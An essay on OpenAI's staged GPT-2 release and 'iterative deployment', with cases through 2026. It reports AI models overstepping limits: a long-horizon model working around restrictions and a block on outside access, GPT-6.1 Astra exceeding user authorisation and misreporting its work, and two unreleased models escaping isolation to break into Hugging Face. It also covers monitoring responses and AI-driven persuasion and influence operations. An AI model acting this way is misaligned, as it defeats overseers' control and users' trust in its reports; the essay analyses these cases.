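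The Burke Institute's operators didn't need a model to fill their website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of a sample of 36 articles had been copied from elsewhere. The evidence from the Iranian operation is similar. Its articles were rated 4 and its social media posts only 2, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and not an ideal source, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* also says that the comments attracted little engagement.

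### Machines that out-argue debaters

The best recent evidence, at least for conversations, is against the explanation that these campaigns failed because their text was unpersuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

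The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more, and faster. They sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

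In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This is the most worrying result about fraud because participants gave away real money, though the sums were much smaller than a scammer would seek.

The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that a propagandist would struggle to get that much attention, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

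By their own figures, the models were about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters, while the two Fish Food accounts differed in reach by a factor of 2,600. This is only a comparison of scale, since a chat and a social media post are very different, but an operator with 827 followers would gain more from using an account with a larger following than from improving the writing.

In April 2025, more than a year before this study, OpenAI removed persuasion from the catastrophic risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, though it had delayed GPT-2 in 2019 largely because of what people might do with convincing text. The study's findings do not contradict the removal, since a model can be more persuasive than any debater without causing a catastrophe. The removal reflects OpenAI's priorities and is not evidence that persuasive models are harmless.

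### What the threat reports miss

A developer's reports of misuse cover only people who use its service. OpenAI discovered one Chinese operation only because an official asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the same user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers. OpenAI has similarly been unable to see how people use GPT-2 on their own computers since its release in 2019.

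The operators who get caught may not be typical either. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told KJZZ that the Russians in the Latin American case were trying to save work, which helped expose them. More careful operators leave fewer traces. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones. No one can tell from such a selection how common each kind of misuse is.

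Much of the evidence of success comes from the operators themselves, who want to impress their bosses. The Russian group asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that the group could take credit for. The revenue figures for the dating scam come from the scammers' messages. The Breakout Scale avoids some of this problem because it measures visible spread. But a campaign that appears in ten newspapers may not change anyone's mind, and a scam can ruin people without spreading.

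OpenAI also has an interest in the finding that text matters less than accounts, since it sells the text. Outsiders can check the Fish Food view counts without trusting the company, but they have no way to check how many operations OpenAI overlooked.

### Wrong, early or aimed at the wrong obstacle?

As far as is known, the misuse feared in 2019 largely did not happen with GPT-2 itself. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen only talk of misuse, and the Medicaid comments came from a student who withdrew them. But the absence of known disasters is weaker evidence for GPT-2, whose use nobody can monitor, than it would be for ChatGPT, and Weiss showed that even the smallest version could be used to get a thousand comments from fake citizens into an official consultation.

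Others would say that OpenAI's fear was right but came too early. All four misuses now have documented cases, and later models removed limitations that had made GPT-2 harder to misuse. Weiss had to discard half of the comments he read. GPT-2 translated badly and could hardly have kept up a romantic conversation for a week. Fraud fits this view best, because the dating scam depended on long conversations in a language that its supervisors did not speak. OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that its concerns might grow over time. But if serious misuse was still years away, a nine-month delay couldn't have protected anyone from it, so the delay has to be justified as practice or as a precaution under uncertainty.

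The influence operations suggest that OpenAI was right about the text and wrong about what was holding propagandists back. In February 2019 it reasoned that cheaper text would mean cheaper disinformation. How much cheaper depends on what else a campaign has to pay for. If writing takes up a share w of the budget and a model makes it free, the same money pays for

1 / (1 − w)

times as many messages. With w at 10 percent, that is only 11 percent more. With w at 90 percent, it is ten times as many. A campaign that has to build up fake accounts, buy advertisements or cultivate editors is probably near the lower end. A fraudster who writes to each victim individually is nearer the upper end, and needs only a few replies to make a living. The formula leaves out people who could not have written the messages at any price, such as scammers who don't know their victims' language, and for them the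 model makes a bigger difference.

OpenAI had partly corrected this mistake by November 2019, when it advised platforms to look beyond the text, so the criticism applies mainly to the February announcement.

Accounts may not remain such an obstacle, though. The business that Anthropic caught used Claude both to write for its fake accounts and to decide how they should engage with other users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage the interactions there. That group's campaign did not spread beyond its own activity, and AiNews says that nothing from the operation using Claude went viral, although its operator was aiming for steady engagement instead. But if models get good at building up accounts that people trust, generated text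 will become much more useful to propagandists than it was in 2019.

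## Is holding a model back part of iterative deployment or its opposite?

Brundage counts the GPT-2 release as an early case of iterative deployment, while OpenAI's 2025 statement contrasts it with that approach. The delay alone can't settle the disagreement, because developers who practise iterative deployment also make people wait. OpenAI's first GPT-3 customers had to apply for access, and most of the public had none.

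A developer can limit a release by giving everyone a weaker model or by giving a few people a strong one. OpenAI mostly did the first with GPT-2 and the second with GPT-3.

| | GPT-2, May to November 2019 | GPT-3 through the API, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What people get | The weights of a smaller model, then of a larger one | Use of a large model on OpenAI's servers |
| Who gets it | Everyone, though a few research partners get the full model early | Approved customers, later almost anyone |
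| What OpenAI can learn from | Public forums and its partners' studies | The requests that customers send |
| Can OpenAI undo the step? | No | Yes, by closing accounts or changing the model |
| What would stop the next step | Misuse of the current model, or a partner's findings | Doubt that OpenAI could detect and stop misuse |

In both columns, OpenAI takes a limited step, watches what happens and then decides whether to go further. This shared procedure is the best argument for Brundage's view.

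Staged release was a cruder version of the method OpenAI uses with its API. With the API, OpenAI watches people use the same model it is thinking of offering more widely, whereas with GPT-2 it watched them use a smaller one and had to guess about the full model. It also couldn't withdraw a model once it was released, so if the full model had turned out much worse than the smaller ones suggested, OpenAI would have found out too late.

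OpenAI had a point in 2025 about a difference in attitude. In 2019 it mostly treated each release as a risk it could take once the previous one had done no visible harm. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI also learns about safety from each release, so waiting delays that learning. But it held this attitude to some extent in 2019, since it published the full model partly to help researchers learn to detect its text.

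A delay can reasonably be counted as part of iterative deployment if people are using some version of the model in the meantime, the developer learns from that use, and what it learns can change the next decision. The GPT-2 release met these conditions from May 2019 onwards. From February to May it met them only in part, because people could use the smallest model but OpenAI had promised only a discussion. Brundage's "100% consistent" is therefore too strong for those eleven weeks, but OpenAI is wrong to contrast the six months that followed with iterative deployment.

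### How OpenAI described the principle over the years

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it reconciled the new product with what it had said about GPT-2 by explaining that it could now restrict access to approved customers and uses. It started with a private trial and planned to "broaden access over time". It reviewed each customer's app before the public could use it, and was most wary of apps that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. The Middlebury Institute, which had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, was again among the researchers with early access. OpenAI was now staging the release by groups of users, rather than by model size as it had with GPT-2.

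By March 2022, OpenAI was listing "starting with a small user base" among its deployment strategies. It had recently ended the waiting list for the API because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. Brundage is the first-named author of both OpenAI's post about this and its May 2019 update on GPT-2, so he helped write about both the principle and the release it supposedly replaced. He is well placed to compare the two, though he also has an interest in his own work looking consistent.

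OpenAI also had reasons other than learning to release models. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email from Altman to the board, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In it, Altman wanted to publish a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, a start-up known for its open models. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. This is one email about a plan that OpenAI did not carry out at the time, but it is a good reason to ask what a company expects to learn from a release before accepting the label "iterative deployment".

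*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) was OpenAI's fullest early statement of the principle. OpenAI wanted to deploy "less powerful versions of the technology" so that the world would not have just one chance to get AGI right. This fairly describes its release of GPT-2, in which it published less powerful versions first. OpenAI also promised to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, with "more caution than many users would like". It said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

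OpenAI had changed its mind about AGI by the time of the 2023 document, which called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", almost the same wording as the 2025 statement. OpenAI had therefore held the continuous view publicly for two years when it contrasted that view with its approach to GPT-2.

The contrast OpenAI drew in 2025 conflicts most directly with its March 2024 comment to a US government agency on open model weights. There, OpenAI began its history with the staged release of GPT-2 and recalled that the absence of significant misuse "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights". It then praised iterative deployment and said it had seen the benefits "across both product releases and weight releases". It didn't apply the term to GPT-2 by name, but GPT-2 was the weight release it had described at most length. The agency was gathering views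 on open models for possible policy, so OpenAI had a motive to present its past decisions as a sensible series. But a year later it drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same episode and did not explain why.

In April 2026, Altman reconnected caution about releasing models with iterative deployment, writing that the worry about GPT-2 had led to it. In the same document, he promised to lean towards caution while a system's effects were uncertain and to loosen restrictions as evidence came in. OpenAI could have explained the GPT-2 release in the same way in 2019. Of the company's own accounts, only the 2025 statement separates holding a model back from iterative deployment.

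### gpt-oss and releases that nobody can undo

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models, the gpt-oss pair, in August 2025, only five months after the 2025 statement. Goldman reported that the models came in two sizes, but OpenAI published them together, so the smaller could not serve as a trial for the larger.

Altman twice postponed the launch of the two gpt-oss models that summer, the second time for more safety tests. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

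OpenAI had recommended such tests in its 2024 comment. The Middlebury study had run a similar test on GPT-2, but only after the smaller models were public. With gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted the results before it released anything.

This was sensible, but OpenAI wasn't learning from use. It delayed the release to test what a hypothetical capable attacker could do. Such a test covers only the attacks the testers think of, and Brundage and his colleagues had found in 2022 that real misuse often took forms they had not expected. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the most useful learning has to come before release. OpenAI's practice in 2025 was closer to its practice in 2019 than the introduction to its statement suggests.

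### Claude Mythos Preview and the GPT-2 precedent

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators recalled GPT-2 as a false alarm and others as the first case of a responsible practice.

Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* recalled that Dario Amodei had insisted in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare. It noted that developers had since built far more powerful models "without unleashing Armageddon", but said of his new warning, "This time, he might be right."

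The Decoder treated GPT-2 more as a precedent. It quoted the engineer Chip Huyen, who had said in 2019 that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might be useful because "it sets a precedent for future projects". The Decoder thought the practice had failed to catch on, with developers choosing instead to test a model, add safeguards and release it, and that Anthropic was now going back to withholding. Its claim that staging failed to catch on is true of releasing a family of models by size. But GPT-3 began as a private trial, so OpenAI, at least, continued to stage access.

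The two cases differ in more than their evidence:

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, faked posts, spam | Attacks on software |
| Evidence of the danger | Text samples, scores on language tests, a generator of fake reviews | Thousands of serious flaws in real software; 181 working attacks in a browser test where the previous model managed 2 |
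| Who could use the strongest model | No outside researchers at first | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| What the delay was for | Public discussion | Finding and repairing flaws |
| Announced next step | A review of the strategy after six months | Safeguards, tried first on a less risky model, then wider release |

Most of the evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, which built the model, ran the tests and benefits if people think the model is exceptionally powerful. Mint also said this, and added that partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for the previous model. It still found the warning credible, partly because Apple, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor, had joined the project. Their participation is some evidence, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million worth of free use, and a company might accept that without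 being especially frightened. The UK institute's finding that Mythos completed most expert-level hacking tasks is better evidence because it came from outside Anthropic, and there was no comparable outside finding about GPT-2 in February 2019.

The delay also had a clearer purpose with Mythos, because there were actual software flaws to repair. In 2019 Howard had compared GPT-2 to a newly discovered software flaw, and EFF had objected that nobody can repair people's willingness to believe what they read. OpenAI had described a case like Mythos in its 2024 comment, writing that if a model posed severe risks, the developer might warn the operators of critical infrastructure or limit access for a while, to give them time to prepare.

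As with GPT-2, the delay is useful only until another developer has an equivalent model. Mint expected rivals to build models with similar hacking skills eventually, and thought that developers of open models, particularly in China, paid less attention to safety.

The restricted release of Mythos counts as iterative deployment by the proposed test. Organisations were using the model, and Anthropic could learn from them and had announced a next step. By the time Marcus wrote about the episode, Anthropic had begun selling a model with added guardrails.

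### What a small group can reveal

Choosing trusted partners limits what a developer can learn. Suppose a fraction p of users would do something that reveals a particular problem. The chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one user in 10,000 would find a new way to abuse the model, a trial with 50 ordinary users has only a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it. For a 95 percent chance, the developer needs about 30,000 users. Trusted partners are even less likely to reveal abuse, because the developer has picked people who are unlikely to abuse anything. Anthropic's partners could show how many flaws Mythos finds, but very little about what criminals would do with it.

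This supports OpenAI's case for wide deployment, at least where the danger is misuse and the developer can cut off users' access. It also explains why the GPT-2 partners had to simulate misuse, and why OpenAI had to watch public forums for actual misuse.

Some problems, however, come from the model's own behaviour, whoever is using it. If such a problem occurs in one long task in a hundred, a few employees can run 300 tasks and have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A developer can therefore learn a lot about these problems while keeping the model almost entirely to itself.

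### A pause inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and only some of its own staff could use it. OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model sometimes worked around restrictions when it could not otherwise finish a task, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and reported back to the user. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company suspended access.

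OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can add up to something forbidden even if each action looks harmless. When OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI described the ones they missed as minor but gave no figures. It then restored limited access.

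OpenAI said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". No one outside the company used the model, and for a time no one inside did either. If holding back that model counts as iterative deployment, it is very hard to say that GPT-2's release was the opposite, since anyone could download part of the GPT-2 family from the first day.

The comparison also shows how far OpenAI has stretched the term "iterative deployment". In 2025 it gave the practice three aims: understanding safety, giving society time to adapt, and letting people enjoy the benefits. A trial among employees helps with the first, though it reveals little about misuse by strangers, and it does hardly anything for the other two. The staged release of GPT-2 served all three to some extent. If "deployment" covers every use of a model, even by the people who built it, a company could keep a model secret for years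 and still claim to be deploying it iteratively.

OpenAI also could not undo everything that happened during the trial. In one case the model got around a block on outside access and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries to a programming contest, with no obvious harm.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

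In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It went beyond what users had authorised, and there were also problems with how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off between staying within bounds and "avoiding laziness", which means not giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models.

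In its 2025 statement, OpenAI allowed for decisions like withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether this decision is part of iterative deployment depends on whether OpenAI uses what it learned in a later model. Rejecting one version is an ordinary part of an iterative process, as when a car maker scraps a prototype.

The public has less evidence about this decision than it had about the GPT-2 decision. In 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, a small model and samples, which critics such as Zhang could use to argue that it was exaggerating. CBS News reports only the company's description of GPT-6.1 Astra, with no test results. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons, but outsiders can hardly judge whether it was too cautious.

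A week later, Altman publicly answered Anthropic's call for slower development. He argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). This is consistent with the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company can tolerate some harm by its users and still refuse to sell a model that exceeds its instructions. But it differs greatly from OpenAI's position in February 2019, when the possibility of scams and fake posts was enough for the company to hold back a model.

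### When there is no next step

In November 2026 the debate turned to whether some models should be released at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these stronger models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

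Mills does not name her sources, and alarmed people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The companies' replies were more guarded. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Unlike the GPT-2 release, keeping models in-house permanently would be the opposite of iterative deployment. The company would still learn how its models behave, but outsiders could not adapt to them, and the company would have no next release in which to apply what it learned. The gap between public and private models would also grow. Trager warned in 2025 that OpenAI's systems might differ too much from one deployment to the next for the method to work well. If a company released a model after years of internal progress,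 the public would experience the sudden jump that OpenAI says it no longer expects.

Permanent secrecy might not prevent harm either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text, so while OpenAI kept the weights to itself, the full model could do nothing to outsiders. Newer models can act on other computers. In the summer of 2026, two unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had kept its own large language model private in 2019.

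Some of the people Mills spoke to favoured a compromise in which companies withhold their strongest models but sell or publish the models' output. OpenAI had mentioned this option in the 2025 statement, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. This approach works well for mathematics because other people can check a proof without using the model that found it. It is harder to see how it would work for a program that people need to talk to, or software too long for anyone to inspect.

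In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift "at some point", but it gave no threshold for deciding that this had happened.
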